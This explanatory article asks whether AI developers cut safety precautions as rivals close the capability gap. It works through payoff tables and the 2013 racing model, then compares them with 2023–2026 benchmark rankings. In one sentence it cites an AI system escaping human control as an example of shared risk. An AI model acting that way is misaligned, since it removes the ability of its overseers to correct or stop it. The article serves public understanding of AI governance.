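# Do AI developers cut safety when rivals catch up? Racing models compared with the record of 2023–2026

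## What is a race to the bottom in AI safety, and who is racing?

In a race to the bottom in AI safety, each AI company lowers its precautions because its competitors do or might, until all of them are less safe than they would jointly choose. The phrase comes from debates about governments that cut taxes or labour standards to attract business. The precautions include testing a model for dangerous abilities, delaying its release until the safeguards work, protecting it from theft and researching why it misbehaves. These take time, staff and computing power that a company could use to build a stronger model or launch earlier.

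Such a race can happen even when every competitor cares about safety. Each may sincerely prefer that all of them be careful and still find that being careful is not in its own interest.

### Two developers and a payoff table

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 12 units of profit. Each decides whether to be careful or hasty without knowing the other's choice. If they make the same choice, each gets 6 units. If only one is hasty, it releases first and takes 10 units, leaving 2 for the other. The first-mover advantage is the extra profit or market share that goes to whoever releases first, here 4 units. Haste also makes a serious accident more likely, and each hasty developer causes 3 units of expected damage to itself and 3 to its rival.

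| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B is careful, A gets 7 by being hasty and 6 by being careful. If B is hasty, A gets 0 by being hasty and −1 by being careful. A therefore does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up with 0 when they could have had 6 each by being careful. Neither can fix this alone, because a developer that went back to being careful would fall from 0 to −1. Mutual haste is the only Nash equilibrium in this table, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

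Let *g* be the market gain from haste, *c* the damage a hasty developer does to itself, and *d* the damage it does to its rival. A developer benefits from haste whenever *g* is larger than *c*. But its rival loses *g*, so when both are hasty the market gains cancel, and each is worse off by *c* + *d* than if both had been careful. In the table, *g* is 4 and *c* is 3, so both developers have an incentive to race.

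If the total damage from each hasty developer stays at 6 units but falls entirely on that developer, a hasty developer facing a careful rival earns 10 − 6 = 4, less than the 6 it would earn by being careful. Against a hasty rival, it earns 0 by being hasty and 2 by being careful. Each developer now does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so the race never starts, even though the technology is as dangerous as before. Risk that falls only on the developer that cuts safety is called private risk, and risk that falls on all developers is called shared risk. A chatbot that loses customers because it gives bad answers is mostly a private risk, while an AI system that escapes human control would be a shared one.

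The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries, points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, such as a person whose likeness is used in AI-generated sexual images. A developer that does not pay for such harm has little financial reason to prevent it, so its *c* in the table is small. Liability law could make *c* larger by making the developer pay, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that some optimists count on this. Bengio and colleagues are less sure, because harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread across whoever built the model, the application and the service around it.

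The size of *g* is just as uncertain. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, money that developers can earn back only by outpacing one another. That suggests the prize is large, but being first may still be worth little, because customers who can switch suppliers quickly may give the leader only a few weeks of extra business.

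The table is also crude because it treats developers as equals who choose once and are either careful or not. A formal model from 2013 lets care vary by degree and lets one developer be ahead of another, so it can be used to study what happens as the capability gap between the leading developer and its nearest rival shrinks.

### The competitors

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. There are few of them, largely because of the cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and if the trend since 2020 continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel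 on AI* (2026).

OpenAI started the present contest when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the capability index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI for roughly a year, and no model has led for as long since. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* that the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic were level on that index at about 174 points by late November 2026. OpenAI also had a stronger internal model, meaning one that it used but had not released. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies generally have internal systems more capable than their public ones. Public scores can therefore misstate who is ahead and by how much.

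Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and has built its reputation on safety. In November 2026 it went public in what Parekh describes as the biggest stock-market listing ever, so it now also has shareholders to satisfy.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. These led the Arena ranking, in which users vote on the answers of anonymous models. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 models took the first three places and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Votes measure what users like, which is not quite the same as capability. Fable 5.2 had the same Arena score as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February that scores only 155.6 on Epoch AI's index, far below the company's best in November.

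Muse Wonder, a model from Facebook's owner, Meta, placed fourth in the same Arena ranking, two points behind the third. That puts Meta close to the leaders, at least in users' judgment.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, has merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as 钛媒体's *四位掌权者，四种命运* (2026) recounts. It is the hardest of the American developers to place. Its Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, when OpenAI's best new model scored 161.3. In August the company claimed to have drawn level with OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer models, as Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, reported.

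The leading Chinese developers, with their model names in parentheses, are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM). Their best model in the November Arena ranking was Kimi K3, in 22nd place. Epoch AI estimates that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. Chinese models still matter to a race among American companies because many are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Customers can turn to these models if the leaders are slow or expensive, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that proves dangerous.

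### The contrary hope: a race to the top

Competition could also make developers more careful. In a race to the top, competitors copy each other's precautions because customers, recruits or regulators reward whoever is safest. This changes the sign of *g* in the payoff table. If the careful developer takes 10 units of the market when its rival is hasty, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

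Anthropic, the best-known holder of this hope, planned to pursue it through a safety framework, which is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. The framework required the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety procedures, so it would have to solve the safety problem before it could build the next model. In the announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company said it hoped that other laboratories would adopt the same standard and that competition would then drive safety work.

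Other companies followed Anthropic's safety practices to some extent. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months, and that some companies also copied its filters against requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

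The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that such a race works for faults that customers notice. An unreliable model annoys its users, so once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to hurry to match it. The essay's objection is that rivals are too slow to adopt other safety measures. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, which is slow in an industry that replaces its best models several times a year. The essay proposes a legal minimum alongside the competition. This seems right where the risk is shared, because a single hasty developer can then do damage that the others' care does not prevent.

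A company can copy the promises in another developer's safety framework without taking the same care over safety. Outsiders can compare those promises with the company's system card, the document it publishes about a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, but the company writes that too.

Anthropic is the company most closely associated with the opposite of a race to the bottom, but it has come to sound less hopeful. When it rewrote its framework in February 2026, it made the race-to-the-bottom argument that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

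### The official warnings and their evidence

Bengio and colleagues warn that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They see the same trade-off between countries, particularly when a government believes that others are not taking comparable precautions.

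In July 2026, the co-chairs of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, wrote that the race for competitive advantage is "leading the world into risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". Their message, quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026), expressed their personal views. The panel's report is less blunt. It warns only that capabilities are improving faster than the methods for managing their risks, and that the gap could lead to catastrophe.

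Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds, and could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states rush AI systems out for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts on average gave this a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years. Only the risk from dangerous capabilities matched it for expected severity. With pragmatic countermeasures the estimate fell to somewhere between 5% and 10%, so the experts evidently thought the race could be influenced. These estimates are beliefs, as the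 study makes clear, and nobody can yet check them against a record of past catastrophes.

All three warnings rest mainly on reasoning about incentives, and the reassuring view has little more evidence behind it. Bengio and colleagues observe that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is "limited evidence on their long-term effectiveness". There is, however, a record of how developers have behaved. Since 2023 they have tested, released, delayed and withheld dozens of models, set budgets for safety research and rewritten their frameworks while rivals gained on them or fell back. The question is whether they took less care when a rival caught up.

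## What does the original racing model predict, and what does it assume?

Much of the later theory of AI races starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first AI, and assumes that this AI will be so powerful that whoever finishes first gains an enormous advantage. Each team can go faster by skipping precautions, and the model calculates how much each will skip when it expects the others to do the same.

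Two of the three people who built the 2013 model had already outlined the problem. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that an accident with advanced AI would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits would be concentrated on whoever developed it first. Their earlier model included random luck in how long development takes. The 2013 model leaves luck out, and its most extreme result depends on that omission.

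### The rules of the race

Each of the *n* teams in the race has a capability *c* (not the *c* in the payoff table), which covers talent, money and whatever else makes a team fast. A team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, µ, and is independent of the other teams' capabilities.

Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 0.7. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.9, and the world then faces a 70% chance of disaster.

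Capability and safety are measured in the same unit, and complete safety sets a team back by one unit of capability. The maximum capability, µ, therefore determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, the capability gap between teams is usually larger than the most a team could lose by taking precautions. If µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on which team skips more precautions.

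A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that *e* = 0.4 means a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

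The name suggests hatred, but *e* depends just as much on how bad the disaster would be. Because the payoffs are on a scale from disaster to victory, enmity is a ratio:

*e* = (value of winning − value of a rival winning) / (value of winning − value of a disaster)

Suppose a company values winning at 10, a rival's success at 6 and a disaster at 0. Then *e* is 4/10, or 0.4. If the company comes to value a disaster at −30 and still values the rival's success at 6, *e* falls to 4/40, or 0.1. Fear of disaster thus makes teams more careful in the 2013 model, because a team that cuts its own safety makes a disaster more likely if it wins. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether players wait or deploy, because it enters each player's payoff in the same way under either choice.

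### Why a small gap makes the leader careless

The central result concerns a race in which the teams know one another's capabilities. Let Δ be the capability gap between the leader and the second team, and *s* the leader's safety level.

The second team is Δ behind, so it can win only by skipping at least Δ more precautions than the leader. Its safety would have to be just below *s* − Δ. If it wins that way, its AI succeeds with about that probability, and its expected payoff is *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which the second team values at 1 − *e*, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It is indifferent between the two when

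*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*)

Subtracting *s* from both sides leaves Δ = *es*, and so

*s* = Δ/*e*

This is the leader's safety in the Nash equilibrium. If the leader took more care, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake. If the leader took less, it would run a needless risk, since it would win anyway. Safety cannot exceed 1, so a leader whose gap is at least *e* takes every precaution.

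With enmity at 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to set its own safety below 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2, which is no better than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff higher than the 0.3 it would get by losing.

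The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*, and it climbs as the gap closes:

| Capability gap Δ | Disaster risk at *e* = 1 | Disaster risk at *e* = 0.5 | Disaster risk at *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Low enmity delays the fall in safety but doesn't prevent it. Teams that barely mind losing to each other stay fully careful until they are almost level, and then safety falls quickly. At exact parity, safety reaches zero for any enmity above zero.

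When the gap is smaller than *e*, the second team's safety level in this equilibrium is (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. This is lower than the leader's level, and it is zero when *e* = 1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a special case of a more general model. The second team loses, so its carelessness never causes a disaster and matters only as a threat that keeps the leader from being more careful. Teams in third place or lower have no influence once Δ is known.

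Emery-Xu and colleagues object to the assumption that the highest score wins for certain. Research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. In their model of two rival states, the chance that the first one wins is

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is a matter of chance. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win and the 2013 formulas return. Races are mostly more dangerous the more decisive they are, because cutting corners then buys a larger improvement in the odds.

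When luck is added to the model, even bitter rivals keep some precautions near parity. If two equally capable teams both choose safety *s*, each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε*m*/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *es*, so the gain is ε*mes*/4. The loss is ε/2, because half the time the team would have won anyway and now has a less safe AI. The two are equal at *s* = 2/(*me*), again capped at 1. With *m* = 4, a lead of half a unit in score wins 88% of the time, so the race is still fairly decisive. Yet two equally capable teams with enmity 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, and with enmity 0.5 they take every precaution. The total collapse in the last row of the table therefore comes from leaving out luck.

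A harder challenge to the 2013 model is that a larger gap between rivals may sometimes raise the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that decide over time, rather than all at once, when to deploy a risky technology. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low, as in the 2013 model, but raises it when enmity is high.

### What happens when teams know less

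Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that cannot see one another's capabilities. In the first version, teams do not know their own capabilities either. The researchers thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what money and knowledge they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

All teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is again worth *es* more than losing, so the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, from the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

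In the second version, each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's. Stronger teams take more care, yet the most capable team still wins. Write *s*′ for the extra safety that a team takes with each extra unit of capability. A cut of ε then lets a team overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *s*′) above its own. The chance that its strongest rival lies in that narrow band is ε(*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻²/((1 − *s*′)µⁿ⁻¹), and overtaking it is worth *es* as before. The cost is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway, which is (*x*/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting gain and cost equal and cancelling what they share leaves

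*es*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*′) = *x*

The solution is *s* = *x*/*K*, capped at 1, where *K* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. With two teams and enmity 1, *K* is 2, so a team with capability 0.4 has a safety level of 0.2, while one with capability 2 takes every precaution. A weak team would rarely win anyway, so it expects to lose little by being careless.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall probability of disaster:

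| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability (private information) | *x*/*K* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*K*) if µ < *K*; otherwise *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every team's capability (public information) | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*; otherwise add (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

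Take two teams with µ = 2 and *e* = 1. With no information, *en* is 2, the same as µ, so the risk is 0. With private information, *K* is also 2, and the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²) = 1/3. With public information it is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. Armstrong and colleagues drew the risks as curves and printed no percentages, but their formulas give these values at µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
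|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These numbers fit the paper's description of its curves. Risk rises with enmity and the number of teams, and it is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. The absolute percentages mean little, since nobody knows µ or *e* for a real race, but the comparisons are informative. For two bitter rivals, learning each other's capabilities turns a safe race into one with a 42% chance of disaster. With five such rivals, the race is already so dangerous that this knowledge adds little risk.

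Under public information, extra teams matter only because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. With *n* teams, that gap averages µ/(*n* + 1), which at µ = 2 is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

Two of these patterns have exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer than private. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 78% if capabilities are private and 67% if they are public. When µ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk under private information. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. When luck also affects who wins, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information riskier than private only in highly decisive races. In one of their worked cases, the order switches at *m* = 6.

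### The predictions

The model makes six predictions that one could compare with how developers behave.

1. The leader takes less care as the gap to its nearest rival shrinks.
2. More competitors mean more risk, except when capabilities are private and skill matters much more than cutting corners.
3. More enmity means more risk.
4. More information about capabilities means more risk in most cases. Knowing nothing is always safest, but public information is sometimes safer than private.
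5. When capabilities are private, the weak teams take the risks. When they are public, the second team plans to take less care than the leader.
6. Risk is higher when skipping precautions buys a lot of speed compared with what skill can buy.

Armstrong and colleagues drew practical advice from these results. They thought little could be done about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, except to steer research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little reward. Enmity looked easier to change, through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects. They added that merging teams would also reduce the number of competitors.

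Bova and colleagues used the model to study one such measure, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. This makes losing less painful, because the winner keeps less of the prize. Suppose two teams with enmity 1 each pledge half the prize to causes that both value at 80% of keeping the money. Their effective enmity drops to 0.56, and at µ = 2 the risk under public information falls from 42% to 25%. The calculation assumes that the winner keeps its promise, which Bova and colleagues recognise as a serious difficulty.

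### The assumptions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented their model as a simple one and suggested several refinements, such as vaguer information about capabilities, levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams, and a process that unfolds over time. In the journal version (2016), they made their practical conclusions conditional on whether the results "persist in more realistic models and analysis". Eight assumptions matter most when the competitors are companies.

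1. There is one finish line. The race ends when somebody builds the first AI, and nothing that teams build on the way earns them anything. Early readers objected that weaker AI is valuable too, so a company wants to have the best system during the race and not only at the end of it.
2. There is one winner. The highest score wins for certain and the others get no share of the market, although they may still value the winner's success.
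3. Disaster comes only at the end, only from the winner's AI, and harms every team equally. It need not mean extinction. Bova and colleagues note that it could be an accident that leads governments to ban the technology altogether. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness contribute to the danger as well, the race became more dangerous.
4. Safety always costs speed, and each further precaution costs as much as the last.
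5. Each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in practice teams might reach the equilibrium through a series of small cuts, each answering the others', but they calculate only where the process ends. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two firms can change their speed at any time, and under some conditions they hold each other back.
6. All teams have the same enmity towards one another.
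7. No regulator, court or customer punishes carelessness. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) agrees that enmity makes the problem worse, but counts market forces, regulation and liability among the things that shape a company's incentives.
8. Teams do not communicate or make agreements. The authors saw agreements as a way to escape a dangerous equilibrium. They also noticed an awkward conflict, since the secrecy that their fourth prediction recommends makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

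The fifth assumption also affects the prediction about information. One early reader pointed out that a company may invest far more in safety once its leaders believe their current work could cause a catastrophe. Learning about its own progress would then make the company more careful. The model leaves this out because its teams know from the start how much risk each level of safety carries.

In the 2013 model, a given gap and level of enmity lead to only one level of safety for the leader. In a bank run, by contrast, the same incentives can support either general calm or general panic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) found that if two states can only race or pause, both racing and pausing are stable under some conditions. Near parity, however, racing still prevails unless the states fear a disaster enough.

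The most practical objection was to the assumption that safety always slows development. Skipping precautions may save time, but accidents, privacy breaches and security failures damage a company's reputation. A product also has to be somewhat safe to be useful, because software that its own developers cannot control is of little use to anyone.

The leader's safety depends on how much safety reduces capability. If complete safety takes away *k* units of capability instead of one, a team's score is *c* − *ks*. The second team must then cut its safety by Δ/*k* to make up a gap of Δ, and the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). Halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 therefore doubles the leader's safety, for example from 0.25 to 0.5 when *e* = 1 and Δ = 0.25. If safety doesn't reduce capability at all, even the smallest lead is enough for complete safety.

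Precautions may differ in how much they slow a team down, and some may not slow it at all. If every precaution up to a safety level of 0.6 also improves the product, no team gains by going below 0.6, and evenly matched teams stop there instead of at zero. They would still give up precautions that customers do not notice, such as months of testing for rare but catastrophic behaviour. The model's warning would then apply only to those precautions.

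## How close did the competitors get, and what would count as a test?

In the 2013 model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team (*s* = Δ/*e*), so testing the model requires a history of that lead. Nobody measures Δ itself. The best substitutes are public rankings of AI models, which leave out unreleased models.

### How the rankings measure a gap

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmark tests into its capability index. It uses overlapping results to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, which puts old and new models on one scale. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index started, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task a model can complete.

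The Arena ranking converts its users' votes into ratings like those in chess. On the chess scale, a 205-point lead means winning about 76% of comparisons, and a 25-point lead means 54%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, tracks these ratings back to 2023.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) averages nine tests, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. It replaces tests that have become too easy, so scores can be compared only within one version of the index. When it replaced tests in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported. In September, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53 within a week because the tests had changed.

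### The gap from GPT-4 to late 2026

Epoch AI lists a score and a release date for each model, so one can work out every developer's best released model on any given day. These are the gaps between developers, using the scores as they stood on 1 September 2026:

| Date | Leader | Second | Gap to second | Gap to tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | Meta | 16.5 | fewer than ten listed |
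| 31 December 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| 31 December 2024 | OpenAI | Google | 7.5 | 18.8 |
| 24 February 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| 31 December 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 5.8 | 15.2 |
| 13 August 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 0.8 | 12.3 |

The first gap was probably smaller than the index shows, because the index has no score for Anthropic's first Claude model. But OpenAI also had a large early lead on the Arena, where its best model scored 1,322 in early 2023 and Google's scored 1,117.

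That lead ended in February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus edged past GPT-4. OpenAI then opened two new gaps with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its o1-mini led by 6.6 points in September 2024. Google and Anthropic had cut this to 1.5 by 11 December, but six days later the full o1 model widened it to 7.5. DeepSeek-R1 cut the gap to 3 points in January 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to less than 1 in February. A chart of year-end figures would make 2024 look like a year of OpenAI dominance, although rivals were close behind for much of it.

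For the rest of 2025 the gap never exceeded 3.4 points, and Google took the lead twice. OpenAI pulled away again with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it in June. Parekh reported that the two companies were level by late November.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These figures overstate the turnover among companies, because OpenAI's new models often replaced its own older ones. In Epoch AI's table, the lead passed from one company to another nine times by August 2026. OpenAI lost it three times to Anthropic and twice to Google, and won it back four times. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI had three stretches of six to seven months in first place. The racing models are about companies, so these longer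 stretches matter more than the seven-week figure.

A one-point lead also represents less time than it used to, because the best models gained about 6 points a year before reasoning models and have gained about 14 a year since. At those rates, the second developer was ten months behind at the end of 2023, six months at the end of 2024, seven weeks at the end of 2025 and three weeks in August 2026. These estimates are rough, since Anthropic closed its estimated ten-month gap in two months.

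How many developers were near the frontier depends on what counts as near. One way to count is to ask whether a developer's best released model was at least as good as anyone's best model six months or a year earlier:

| Developers behind by at most | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| One year | no data | 9 | 8 | 10 |

Most of the growth in the number of competitors came in 2024. The number has not risen steadily since then, but the membership has changed. Meta fell to tenth place in 2025 and recovered in 2026, and Moonshot AI ranked third by August.

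### Where the rankings disagree

Small gaps on Epoch AI's index are not reliable. The 90% confidence intervals of most leading models extend two or three points either way, so the 0.8-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026 is effectively a tie. The leader for the end of 2025 also changed between editions of the index. Epoch AI first gave all versions of GPT-5.2 one score of 152.0, 2 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but later scored GPT-5.2 Pro separately and put it 2 points above. Only the gaps of 5 points or more show a clear leader, and even the one at the end of 2023 is uncertain because the early scores are rough.

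The rankings also differ. In March 2026, Anthropic led the Arena with 1,503 points, followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481), but OpenAI led Epoch AI's index by 3.6 points. In June, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of any rival, while on Epoch AI's index it led by less than 1. Much of that difference arises because Artificial Analysis compared it with the ordinary GPT-5.5, not the stronger Pro version. The ordinary version trails Claude Fable 5 by 3.8 points on Epoch AI's index as well.

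Google's position is especially hard to determine. In early September 2026 it ranked seventh among companies on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese developers. A month later, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Google first on the Arena. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) recorded 60 points for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had about 62 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 professional tasks. With Gemini 4 first on the Arena, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could each claim to have the best public model.

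Whether Chinese developers have caught up depends on the ranking. Stanford HAI says the gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed": DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 Arena points of the best American model in February 2025, and the gap was 39 points in March 2026. But an American model has always led Epoch AI's index, with Chinese models up to 14 months behind. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was about as good as the best American models of four months earlier.

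Open-weight models show a similar split. On the Arena, they trailed the best closed models by 174 points in May 2023, 7 in August 2024 and 49 in March 2026. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. On Artificial Analysis' index, the gap grew from 3 points to 12 in October 2026, when the company moved most of the index to tests with private questions or answers. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests, which would explain the jump and mean that public tests understate the gap.

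Safeguards also affect the measured gap. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, an older, weaker model sometimes answers it instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index, and Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers in the score. A developer can therefore appear to fall behind by adding safeguards or to catch up by removing them.

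### Why the record is a poor experiment

In the model, the same leader facing the same dangers takes less care when its lead is smaller. An ideal test would compare many AI industries that differ only in the size of the leader's lead, but there is only one AI industry. As rivals caught up with OpenAI between 2023 and 2026, AI models also became more dangerous, the sums at stake grew, the public paid more attention, and governments began to regulate.

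Because of these changes, simply comparing 2023 with 2026 proves little about whether competition reduces safety. New laws and greater danger give companies reasons to take more care, which could hide a real effect of competition. More money gives them reasons to hurry, so safety could decline even if the gap had no effect.

Short episodes are more useful because the gap between competitors can change a lot in ten weeks, while laws and budgets change little. In Epoch AI's index, the gap clearly closed four times: from August 2023 to February 2024, from September to December 2024, from December 2024 to February 2025, and from April to June 2026. The periods between these closings matter too. If care falls when rivals catch up and recovers when the leader pulls away, a steady trend such as growing regulation cannot explain the pattern.

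OpenAI was the leader in all four cases, so they are better evidence about one company than about leaders in general. The best case with Anthropic as the leader is from September 2026. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis rated Anthropic's best model 5 points ahead of its nearest rivals, but six days later it rated the model level with OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. The tests also changed that week, which may explain some of the narrowing.

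Another approach is to compare developers at the same moment. The public mood and the available technology are much the same for all of them, though the laws sometimes differ, and some are under more pressure than others. But they also differ in wealth, culture and how dangerous their models are, so this comparison is weaker than following one company over time.

Published scores also lag behind decisions. A company chooses its testing schedule weeks or months before a release, based on what it expects its rivals to do. It could therefore cut back on safety work before the gap closes on any public ranking.

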